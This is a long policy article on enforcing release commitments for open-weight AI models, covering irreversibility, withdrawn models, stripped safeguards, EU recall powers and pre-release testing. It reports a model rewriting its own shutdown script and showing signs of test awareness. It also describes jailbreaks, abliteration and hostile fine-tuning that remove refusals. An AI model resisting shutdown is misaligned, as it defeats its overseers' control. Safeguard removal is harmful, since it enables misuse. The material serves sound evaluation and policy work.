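# Release commitments for open-weight AI models: agreements that must work before the weights are published

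## What open weights are and why agreements focus on the release decision

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone can then download the model, run it and alter it. A closed model stays on computers its developer controls, and people can use it only through a service that the developer can change or switch off. Both kinds are widely used at the end of 2026, and the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a matter of months.

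Release commitments are promises that open-weight developers make about which tests they will run on a model before publishing it, which results would stop them from publishing it, and how long they will wait. The timing matters because a developer that regrets a release can take down its own download page but cannot delete copies that others have already downloaded.

### What a developer hands over

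Training a language model means running it on a vast number of examples and repeatedly adjusting its parameters to improve its outputs. The resulting model can be very large. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese startup Moonshot, has three trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) pointed out in a 2024 report on open weights that customising a finished model typically takes much less technical knowledge, money and computing power than training a new one. Anyone who downloads the weights can therefore customise the model without the expense of training it.

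The most important cheap step is fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training it further on new data. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes, or a university on a language that the original training data barely covered. The same procedure can remove the effects of safety training.

Developers protect their models against misuse in two ways. They train a model to decline harmful requests, which makes the refusals part of the weights. They also run filters, separate programs on the provider's servers that check what users send and what the model returns. Anyone who downloads published weights gets the refusals, which fine-tuning can remove, but not the filters. A company that hosts a downloaded model can add its own filters, but nobody can make every downloader do so.

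"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that many supposedly open releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can modify the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Controlling dangerous abilities depends on the weights, because they are all a person needs to run and change the model.

A developer can host a model without publishing its weights, and vice versa. The "release decision" is the decision to publish the weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). For those twelve days, Kimi was in practice a closed model. Amazon did both at once with its Ergo model in December. Customers can use it on Amazon's cloud or download it from Hugging Face, the main public repository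 for weights (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). The Chinese developer DeepSeek now assesses the risks of hosting and publishing separately, according to Liu (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### Promises that end on publication

Suppose a developer finds, a month after launch, that a criminal group is using its model to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). If the model is closed, the developer can search its logs to see what the group did, suspend the accounts, filter similar requests, and replace the model with a corrected version for every user overnight. If none of that works, it can withdraw the model. The developer could have promised a government any of these steps before launch and been able to keep the promise.

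If the developer has published the weights, it has no logs of what the group does on its own machines and no accounts to suspend. It can publish a corrected version, but the group has no reason to install it. The UK government's AI Security Institute's July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, lists much the same lost options and describes the loss as permanent.

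Licence terms still formally apply after the weights are published. A developer can forbid military use, for example, and in principle sue those who ignore the ban. Özcan and colleagues doubted how much this achieves, citing allegations that Meta's open-weight models had been used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

The safeguards on closed models can fail too. Users find prompts that get around refusals, and NTIA noted that some have removed safeguards by fine-tuning closed models through the developer's own service. But the developer of a closed model can respond when this happens, unlike the developer of a model whose weights have been released.

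The developer of a closed model can also choose its users from the start. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to build sophisticated exploits without human help, only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong abilities of the same kind. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques for getting past GLM-5.3's safeguards succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and so has an interest in the comparison. But AISI found similar weaknesses in earlier open-weight models. When DeepSeek's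 V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the testers got past the refusal by asking again a few times.

Users want open weights largely because the developer gives up control of the model. A company that runs a model on its own machines sends no data to the provider, can adapt the model to its work, and need not worry that someone will later alter or retire it. This makes negotiating an agreement awkward for an open-weight developer, which cannot offer to withdraw a model after release because a model it could withdraw would not be open-weight.

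### Who publishes strong models, and how far behind they are

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest overall, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 did best on cybersecurity in an October ranking, and DeepSeek remains a major publisher. The strongest American model is Ergo, whose weights Amazon (2026) published on 1 December. Amazon's comparison tables also include open-weight models from Meta and the French company Mistral. An agreement on release would therefore need parties in at least three jurisdictions.

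The size of the gap depends on what one measures. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each major open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure and Ergo was 177 days behind. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, and then drops. Flagship releases since 2024 have mostly arrived between two and six months late, so there is little sign that the gap has collapsed or widened. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of that research group's findings, gives similar averages of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

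Public benchmarks may somewhat overstate the abilities of open-weight models. On one public coding test that Amazon reported, Kimi scored 77.9 and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On software tasks that Amazon drew from its own business and kept out of its training data, Kimi scored 58.6 and Opus 5.5 scored 85.3. Amazon chose those tasks and has a product to sell, but a difference that large is hard to explain by the choice of tasks alone. Raschka also cautioned that companies may have reached a given score earlier with models they kept private.

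In cybersecurity the gap looks wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 in October 2026 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and thought that its tests slightly understated the open-weight models' abilities. AISI's December follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that the gap had stayed broadly the same while the available capabilities had increased. Kimi matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks that AISI had built to test attacks.

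A lag of this size both helps and complicates an agreement. It helps by giving warning. NTIA worried in 2024 that evidence of danger might emerge only after a model was public, but if a closed model with similar abilities has been in use for months, testers have some idea of what to look for in the open-weight one, and defenders have had time to fix their software.

The lag complicates any estimate of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond existing models and tools. NTIA recommended comparing a planned release with closed models, other technology such as search engines, and weights that are already public. A developer can nearly always point to a closed model that does as much, and often to a rival's open-weight model that does almost as much. NTIA did not accept this as an excuse for publishing an unsafe model. But if a competitor is a few weeks behind and has made no commitment,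 one developer's restraint may do little to delay the release of a similar model.

### What "enforceable" can mean

People who call a rule enforceable may mean that others can see a breach, prevent it, or punish it. A developer breaches an agreement on open weights by publishing weights that the agreement required it to withhold. Such a breach is very easy to see in one respect, and it is impossible to reverse.

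Outsiders can easily see when a model is published, because a developer that wants people to use it has to tell them where to get it. Moonshot named the date in advance. But outsiders cannot tell from a download page whether the developer should have withheld the model. That depends on what the model can do, so somebody has to test it to determine whether the release was a breach.

Agreements on open-weight models have to prevent a breach before the weights are published. If a company launches a closed model in defiance of an agreement, a regulator who takes three weeks to react can still end the breach by having the service shut down. With open weights, the regulator has no such time to react. MacCarthy, a technology policy scholar at Georgetown University, quotes a reporter's view that published weights spread around the world "in minutes", though he rejects the conclusion that a ban would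 be useless (MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*).

A developer can still be punished after a release, because it is usually a known company with staff, customers and money. But a fine does not bring back the weights, so it can only help by deterring releases, whether this one or the next. Imposing a fine also requires a court or government with power over the company. MacCarthy considers this the real obstacle, since American law is hard to enforce against a developer in China.

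### The claim, and three kinds of agreement

Many who think about open-weight models conclude that an agreement can be enforced only at the release decision. The strongest argument for this view is based on who controls the weights. Until publication, one identifiable organisation does, so a tester knows whom to ask for access, and an order not to publish keeps the model from everyone else if the developer obeys it. After publication, an unknown number of people in every country hold the weights, and none of them signed the agreement. Even a willing developer can no longer do what a later ruling might require. Any duty meant to keep a dangerous model out of circulation must therefore be fulfilled before the weights are published.

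The claim that the release decision is the only point of control is open to challenge. Buytaert, the founder of the open-source software project Drupal, argues that control over an open-weight model passes to several parties, including repositories, which decide which files to carry, and product builders, who decide which tools and data a model can reach (Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*). MacCarthy adds that most people would get a banned model from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on a large company's cloud, and a government can give orders to both. These are good objections to the claim when it is about harm in general, but they have less force in the case that worries governments most, a capable group that already has a copy and its own hardware. Buytaert accepts that if a model greatly lowered the barrier to a catastrophe, publication might be the last point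 at which anyone could intervene.

If the claim is even roughly right, an agreement has to take effect in the weeks or months before the weights are published. The proposals take three main forms, which can be combined.

Under shared testing, a government institute or other developers run common tests on each model before its developer publishes it, and the developers share the results. For some of the tests, the testers must first remove the model's refusals and filters, as a hostile user would. The developer still decides whether to publish, but it gives up time and some secrecy. The other parties can easily notice if a test report is missing.

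An agreement on thresholds goes further by taking part of the decision away from the developer. The parties write down in advance a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to break into a defended company network unaided, and agree to withhold the weights of any model that reaches it. The developer may still offer that model as a hosted service. Such an agreement depends on how the ability is measured and on who decides when a developer and a tester disagree about what the results show.

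Delayed release requires the least sacrifice from developers. The developer offers the model only through controlled access for a fixed period, then publishes the weights. In 2024, NTIA described a looser version called staged release, intended to reveal risks at one stage before access widens at the next. Compliance is simple to check because it depends on a date. The benefit depends on what defenders can repair during the delay, and Moonshot's twelve days would have given them little time.

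## What can still be controlled after weights are published

Developers sometimes regret a release within days. At least three Microsoft models have been removed from Hugging Face since 2024, and each time somebody else kept a copy available.

### Three withdrawn models

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model, and they re-uploaded it to Hugging Face and GitHub, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. WizardLM's release post shows that two of the three models carried the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone redistribute copies. OctoAI, a commercial host, wrote in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* that it had only just put WizardLM-2 on its servers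 when Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI kept offering it as an experimental model and published its own toxicity results.

VibeVoice, which turns text into long stretches of realistic speech, stayed online for longer. Microsoft opened the project on 25 August 2025, published the weights of the largest version a day later, and deleted them on 4 September. It explained in the project's log, *VibeVoice* (2025), that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". A volunteer backed up the code and the weights, turned the code into a package that anyone can install, and promised on the package's page, PyPI's *VibeVoice* (2025), to add the fine-tuning tools that Microsoft had planned but not yet released. Microsoft at first said the project would stay disabled until it was confident that nobody could use it outside its intended scope. It is hard to see how anyone could have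 met that condition, and the log no longer contains it. A user's collection of speech models, Hugging Face's *vibevoice-models*, lists the withdrawn weights under their original MIT licence, which also permits copying.

Microsoft (2026) published the weights of Mage-Flow, an image generator, on 22 July 2026. M-vdBerg, in *Mage-Flow*, reports downloading them around 30 July, before the original disappeared, and now offers an identical copy. M-vdBerg does not explain why the original was removed, and promises to delete the copy if a rights holder asks. The copy may still be available partly because Microsoft has not objected.

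Nobody thought that any of these models could cause a catastrophe, and there is no sign that Microsoft pursued the copies. The cases are therefore weak evidence of what a determined developer with a court order could achieve. They do show how quickly a model can be copied, since a few hours were enough for WizardLM-2, when nobody had any reason to expect it to be withdrawn.

Deleting a model's official download page can still make the model much harder to get, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a large review of the field. But nobody can reliably stop existing copies from circulating, and there may be a great many of them. People download OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. When outsiders found in April 2025 that an update had made the closed GPT-4o flatter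 its users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version, which it could not have done with gpt-oss.

A developer can give up even this partial control at release. The French company Mistral published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that, as NTIA pointed out, is designed so that no single party can control it.

### How long built-in safeguards last

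The surviving copies matter more because the safety training in them usually does not last. Hugging Face listed about 600 "abliterated" models in 2024, which are models edited so that they no longer refuse requests. By May 2026 it listed more than 6,000, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), and the editing had become far easier for people without much expertise. The editing is also quick. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and by 11 November Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, had found a version on the site that its uploader advertised as unrestricted.

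Careful preparation by the developer does not prevent users from removing a model's safeguards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for extra safety testing, and hundreds of abliterated versions appeared anyway. A longer report on open weights by Özcan and colleagues also cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something else, and standard tests often failed to detect the change.

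The number of edited models does not measure the harm they cause. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote one of the popular editing tools, told Stokel-Walker that it merely "turns a model into an answering machine". This is partly fair, but how dangerous an edited model is depends on the information it contains, so researchers have tried to build models without dangerous information from the start.

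One approach, unlearning, trains unwanted knowledge out of a finished model, but its record is poor. Developers of such defences often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attack these defences, the best hold for several hundred steps of fine-tuning and many fail within a few dozen. Each step is one small adjustment of the weights and may use several examples. The defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

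Filtering the training data has worked better, because the model never learns the material. In 2025, several teams used filtering to greatly reduce what models knew about biological threats, and some of the filtered models withstood thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. One of these studies was led by Kyle O'Brien, who is also an author of the review. Its filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it removed many harmless documents. However, another team found that one form of filtering did nothing useful for gpt-oss, and developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to work out why.

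The review suggests that filtering lasts when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It does not seem to last when the aim is to prevent a tendency, such as toxic language, or to remove a narrow topic. Whether it can work against hacking is an open question, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, and cybersecurity is where current open-weight models are causing the most concern. People can also get around a filter without fine-tuning. O'Brien's team found that a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or paper containing the answer.

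Even the good results seem to impose only a modest financial cost on an attacker. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker may have more trouble finding suitable training data than paying for the computing, but Casper and colleagues are unsure how much of an obstacle that is. Filtering probably works best against people who would not know what data to look for.

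Could a developer publish a model and keep an off switch? Researchers have considered three ways of doing so:

- The developer could publish most of the model and keep a few layers on its own server. Attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, at least in the small models that researchers have tested.
- It could lock the model to approved, secure hardware, which few users have.
- It could publish the model in encrypted form and keep control of the inputs. Current methods handle models with tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is at least 30,000 times larger than that.

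In any case, Casper and colleagues do not count such releases as open-weight, because users could not run the whole model independently.

### Licences, hosts and cloud companies

A licence that lets everyone copy a model, as the licences for VibeVoice and Mage-Flow did, gives the developer little help in withdrawing it. A developer that wanted to be able to withdraw a model could write a licence that it could end by giving notice. Banks and hospitals would probably comply, which would help if the model had a defect that harmed ordinary users, but a criminal group would ignore the notice.

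Hosting sites have more practical influence. GitHub told NTIA that most things people post online remain obscure, and that wide availability depends on platforms that help users find and share them. Hugging Face has sometimes used this influence. In early October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3, the Chinese model with strong hacking abilities. The uploader had labelled that version "abliterated for offensive cyber". But Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another version with its refusals removed to anyone who accepted some conditions. Hugging Face did not answer questions about the difference. Its policy forbids models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but it is unclear whether that covers a model that simply never refuses.

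Stricter policing by model hosts would do some good. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip the safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and distributing the modified models on a mass scale. Hosts struggle to find the models that break their rules because there are so many files. Newer techniques can infer from a model's weights which other model it came from, which might help a host recognise a banned model under a new name.

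Cloud companies matter most for the largest models. NTIA reasoned in 2024 that legal takedown requests are more likely to work against big or heavily used models, because these tend to run in commercial data centres. Mage-Flow has four billion parameters and needs 18 to 20 gigabytes of memory, which one expensive gaming card can supply. Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would take up 1.5 terabytes, so nearly everyone who uses the full model must rent machines or go to a company that already runs it. If governments told the big cloud companies to stop hosting Kimi, most of its users would quickly lose access.

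The order would miss organisations with their own servers, clouds in countries that did not take part, and smaller models derived from the large one. A cloud company that rents out bare machines may not know what its customers run on them. These gaps matter little for reducing everyday fraud, but a great deal for stopping a well-funded group from attacking a power grid.

### The EU's power to recall a model

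Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can "request" that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses can face a fine.

The EU began enforcing its AI Act against providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported, although it has postponed its rules for some high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and for others to August 2028. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies on 24 August. Asked on 11 September about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission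 could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable, and explained that a structured dialogue normally comes first, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

Article 93 could work well for a closed model, because the provider can cut off European users. The provider of an open-weight model could delete its download page and perhaps ask hosts to do the same. But Article 93 is addressed to providers, and the people who already hold copies are not providers. If a dialogue took a month, people could also keep downloading the model during that time.

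The EU's powers are more useful before publication. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate a model before its release. If it found a serious risk and restricted the model while the developer still had the only copy, it would keep the weights from spreading, which a later recall could not do. This would depend on the developer wanting to do business in Europe and on the Commission knowing about the model in time.

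### Guarding the weights before release

A promise to withhold a model is worth little if somebody can steal it. Once a thief publishes the weights, nobody can recover the downloaded copies, just as if the developer had released them. In a milder case that NTIA cited, someone in 2023 leaked a Meta language model that the company had shared only with approved researchers. Companies that handle weights are also targets for automated attack, as happened earlier in 2026 when AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

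A company that plans to publish a model's weights soon has little commercial reason to spend heavily on guarding them beforehand. If test results then require it to withhold the model under an agreement, a model judged too dangerous to release will be protected only by security meant for one the company expected to give away. An agreement on withholding should therefore set security requirements that apply before anyone knows the test results.

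### How far "only" is justified

Some controls can be enforced at points other than the release decision. Developers can limit what a model learns and guard the model. After publication, model hosts and cloud companies can make a dangerous model harder to find and, if it is very large, harder to run. These measures could prevent much casual misuse.

Controls that remain after publication do not take a model away from a skilled group that has a copy and its own hardware, and researchers have not yet built anything that would. The decision to release the weights is therefore the last point of control against such a group. That decision is also much easier to check than a promise about training data, which most developers keep private. An agreement could reasonably ask for filtered data and good security while applying its main obligation to the decision to publish.

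### Why irreversibility favours waiting

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, explained why a decision that nobody can undo deserves extra caution. Suppose a planner must choose whether to build on a piece of wild land, and the expected benefits of building are slightly larger than those of preserving it. Waiting a year may still be better, because the planner could then decide with better knowledge of what the land is worth, and that knowledge would be useless if the land had already been built on. A simple comparison of expected benefits leaves out the value of keeping the choice open. The argument holds even for a planner who has no dislike of risk and cares only about the average result.

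Publishing weights has the same structure, and some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose that a model is worth +10 to the world if it is safe and −200 if it is dangerous, and that there is a 4% chance that it is dangerous. Releasing it now is worth

0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 200 = 1.6.

The result is positive, so a developer that compared only "release" and "never release" would publish.

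Now suppose that a conclusive test is possible, and that waiting for it costs 1, because users get a safe model later and so get 9 from it instead of 10. If the test shows that the model is dangerous, the developer withholds it and the result is zero. Waiting is worth

0.96 × 9 = 8.64.

That is more than five times the value of releasing now, although the chance of danger is the same in both cases. The developer gains because it can act on what it learns.

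If recall worked, the answer would change. Suppose that the developer could pull the model back after the first signs of trouble and limit the loss to 20. Releasing now would then be worth

0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 20 = 8.8,

which beats waiting. This is roughly the position of a company with a closed model, and it explains why the same company can sensibly launch a service early and still hesitate over the weights.

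In this example, immediate release becomes the better choice only if hosts, cloud companies and regulators can together prevent more than 88% of the harm from a dangerous model, reducing the loss from 200 to below 24. Nothing in the record of withdrawn models and stripped safeguards suggests that they could do that against a capable attacker. Waiting can be better even when the chance of danger is low. With a possible loss of 200 and a loss of 1 from waiting, the chance only has to be above about 0.5%.

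No real test is conclusive, but even a weak one can make waiting better than immediate release. If the test never flagged a safe model as dangerous, it would need to catch only a little over 12% of dangerous models for waiting to be better. If the developer waits but learns nothing because it runs no test, and then publishes anyway, the value falls to 0.64, which is worse than publishing at once.

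Supporters of open weights can argue, with some justification, that some knowledge comes only from release. Casper and colleagues note that publishing DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the best of its time. But a developer can get much of the same information, while there is still time to act on it, by giving outside researchers access to the weights without publishing them.

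Competition is a harder problem for the argument, because waiting prevents harm only if no one else publishes an equally dangerous model in the meantime. With everything else in the example unchanged, the developer does better to release now if the chance that a rival publishes such a model is above 88%.

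## Shared testing before release

Delaying a release is worthwhile only if somebody learns something in the meantime. A developer can test its own model, but it has a financial interest in a reassuring result, and its rivals have little reason to trust what it reports. In shared testing, outsiders run some or all of the tests.

In rough outline, a full procedure would begin with the developer giving notice that it intends to publish a model's weights and giving testers access to the model. The testers remove its safeguards and see what it can do. They then estimate how much more dangerous users could make it with extra training and better tools. Finally, they write a report, and somebody outside the company reads it before the weights are published. A developer can weaken the evidence at each step, often without lying.

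### Notice and access

Testers need time, and the developer usually decides how much they get. Before publishing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI asked outside reviewers to check how it was testing the model for worst-case misuse. One of them was METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's guidelines limited the reviewers to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. That would rule out most laboratory studies with human volunteers, even useful ones. An agreement could count the testing period from the day testers have a working copy of the model, so that a developer can't shorten it by giving notice early and delivering the model late.

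The developer also decides which version the testers see. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested a near-final version of gpt-oss with abilities similar to the final one's. This was probably harmless, but a less careful company could hand over an early version and keep training. Such a switch is easy to catch with open weights. Testers can record a cryptographic hash of the files they tested, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes. Anyone who downloads the published weights can then check that they match, which users of a closed model can't do.

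Testers who reach a model only through an API can send it inputs and read its outputs, but they cannot alter it. Testers who have the weights can do whatever a future downloader could. A closed developer has good reason to keep its weights from outsiders, but a company that plans to publish them next month has much less reason to. Its remaining concern is theft before release, so the testers would need security as good as its own.

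The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the point that access alone is not enough. Much also depends on who picks the questions. OpenAI asked METR about its testing method, and METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights. The American developer Thinking Machines Lab gave four outside organisations early access to its open-weight model Inkling and a wider brief, according to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Scale AI looked for answers that broke the company's rules, Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users, FAR.AI covered weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The developer chose these testers, but under an agreement the other parties could choose at least some of them.

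### Taking the safeguards off

One of OpenAI's tests shows why testers have to remove a model's refusals. It consists of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, on which human experts score about 20%. The safety-trained gpt-oss scored roughly zero because it refused to answer, so that score alone, though accurate, would have badly misled readers about what the model could do. After Wallace and colleagues trained the refusals away and trained the model further in biology, it scored higher than the experts.

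The British defence think tank RUSI (2026) distinguishes a model from a system, which is the model plus its interface, filters and setting. A test of DeepSeek's website covers a system, so it can miss what someone could do with the downloaded model. Testers can easily run the model without its filters, but they have to retrain or edit it to remove its refusals. A developer that removed only the filters could truthfully say it had tested the model "without guardrails".

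Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) provides the clearest recent measurement of what the filters do. Concordia, a safety organisation based in Beijing, tested the model with and without guardrails on cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. It compared the model with its April predecessor, two other Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In all five areas, V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

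V4 Pro's behaviour was more worrying than its abilities. It rewrote the script meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. The figure without guardrails is the one that matters for a release decision. When attackers adapted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) to V4 Pro, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology.

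Concordia advises caution about the shutdown result because V4 Pro often showed signs of knowing it was being tested. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, or may treat the shutdown script as a puzzle it is supposed to solve. The gap between 40% and 12% is therefore easier to interpret than either figure alone.

Concordia also worked entirely through an API. It checked its logs for refusals that might have lowered the model's ability scores, but it did not retrain the model as a determined attacker would, so those scores could be too low.

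DeepSeek has since promised to do some of this testing earlier. Its policy of 3 December 2026 commits it to retesting every model without external guardrails before publishing the weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). It is less clear whether DeepSeek will also train the refusals away.

### Estimating what users could add

People who download a model can also train it to do new things. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that assessing the worst case for an open-weight model requires testing it under malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI's gpt-oss study is still the best-documented attempt to do this for a real release.

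Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical skill, millions of dollars to spend on computing and the ability to collect dangerous data, but who could not train such a model from scratch. They then took the role of that attacker, using OpenAI's best internal methods of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired answers. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate dropped almost to zero, and it kept its general abilities.

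For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols in which another model had inserted errors for it to find. For hacking, they used 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, which are security puzzles solved by finding a hidden string of text.

The biology training worked fairly well. OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that it had judged to be below its "High" danger level. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. On four more tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. The hacking training achieved very little. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it had hints. OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological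 risk, and published it.

The hacking result is a less reliable guide to newer models. The retrained model failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time poorly, misusing its tools and giving up on promising approaches, and more practice at hacking puzzles did not fix them. Open-weight models have since become much better at long tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched a strong closed model on simulated networks. The same training might improve a model like that considerably more.

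The choice of comparison also affects the conclusion. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so if anything they made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. A developer that wanted a flattering result could compare its own unmodified model with the most dangerous modified rival it could find.

Thinking Machines ran a fine-tuning study on Inkling too, and concluded from all its tests that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It did not think matching those models was enough, so it also asked whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

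Even if every developer carefully compares its model with the last open release, each can find that its model adds little risk while the total risk rises to a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues warned of this in 2025 and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

### Who controls the report

METR made 17 recommendations on gpt-oss. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, and METR thought OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. However, METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI asked for one material cut, a reference to differences between an early draft of the study and the published version. METR says its conclusions did not change.

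OpenAI only partly met one of METR's urgent requests, and that request was the most important for an agreement. METR had asked what results would count as "High" capability. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. METR could therefore check how OpenAI measured the model, but not what results would have stopped the release.

Concordia had better terms. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the evaluation, but the two organisations agreed beforehand on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek had no right to review, revise or veto the findings. The weakness was that the public got the evidence 104 days after the weights, whatever DeepSeek itself knew earlier. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that DeepSeek released the model on 13 August and Concordia published on 25 November.

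A developer can also commission several evaluations and publish only the most favorable. Medical researchers address this problem by registering trials before they start, so that others notice when results are not published. Parties to a release agreement could register each evaluation, with its thresholds and the date its report is due. METR similarly suggests that developers publish their thresholds in advance, or at least share them with reviewers before testing begins.

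Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full report might teach attackers how to modify the model. Wallace and colleagues only outlined their methods and kept the retrained weights private. One solution is to give the complete report to the other parties' testing institutes and a summary to the public.

DeepSeek's new policy only partly meets the need for shared testing. The company will keep its evaluators organisationally separate from the teams that manage releases, and it will publish a model card with each model, listing the risks evaluated and the reasons for release. But it does not promise to publish its full analysis of how far its most capable models are from its danger limits. Unless it shared that analysis privately, other parties would have to take its word on the models that worried them most.

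### How rare these tests are

Few developers test open-weight models in ways suited to open weights. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It argues that existing evaluation practices, mostly designed for closed models, miss risks specific to open weights, and it proposes a set of "proportional" approaches instead. One family met all four of the approaches numbered PE1 to PE4, and most met none of them.

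Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, with a published report of pre-release tests that included hostile fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' account of Inkling is a second such report. Other companies may have run similar tests without describing them, but undisclosed tests don't help anyone decide whether to trust those companies.

Testers have no standard method. Casper and colleagues point out that results can change with the training settings and data, and that researchers measure an attacker's effort differently, for example in training steps, computing power or amount of text. Two honest teams could easily reach different conclusions about the same model. An agreement could fix a minimum budget and a common set of attacks. But developers might then harden their models against exactly those attacks, and defences that withstand one kind of tampering often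 fail against another, so testers would need to keep some of their methods secret.

### The American review

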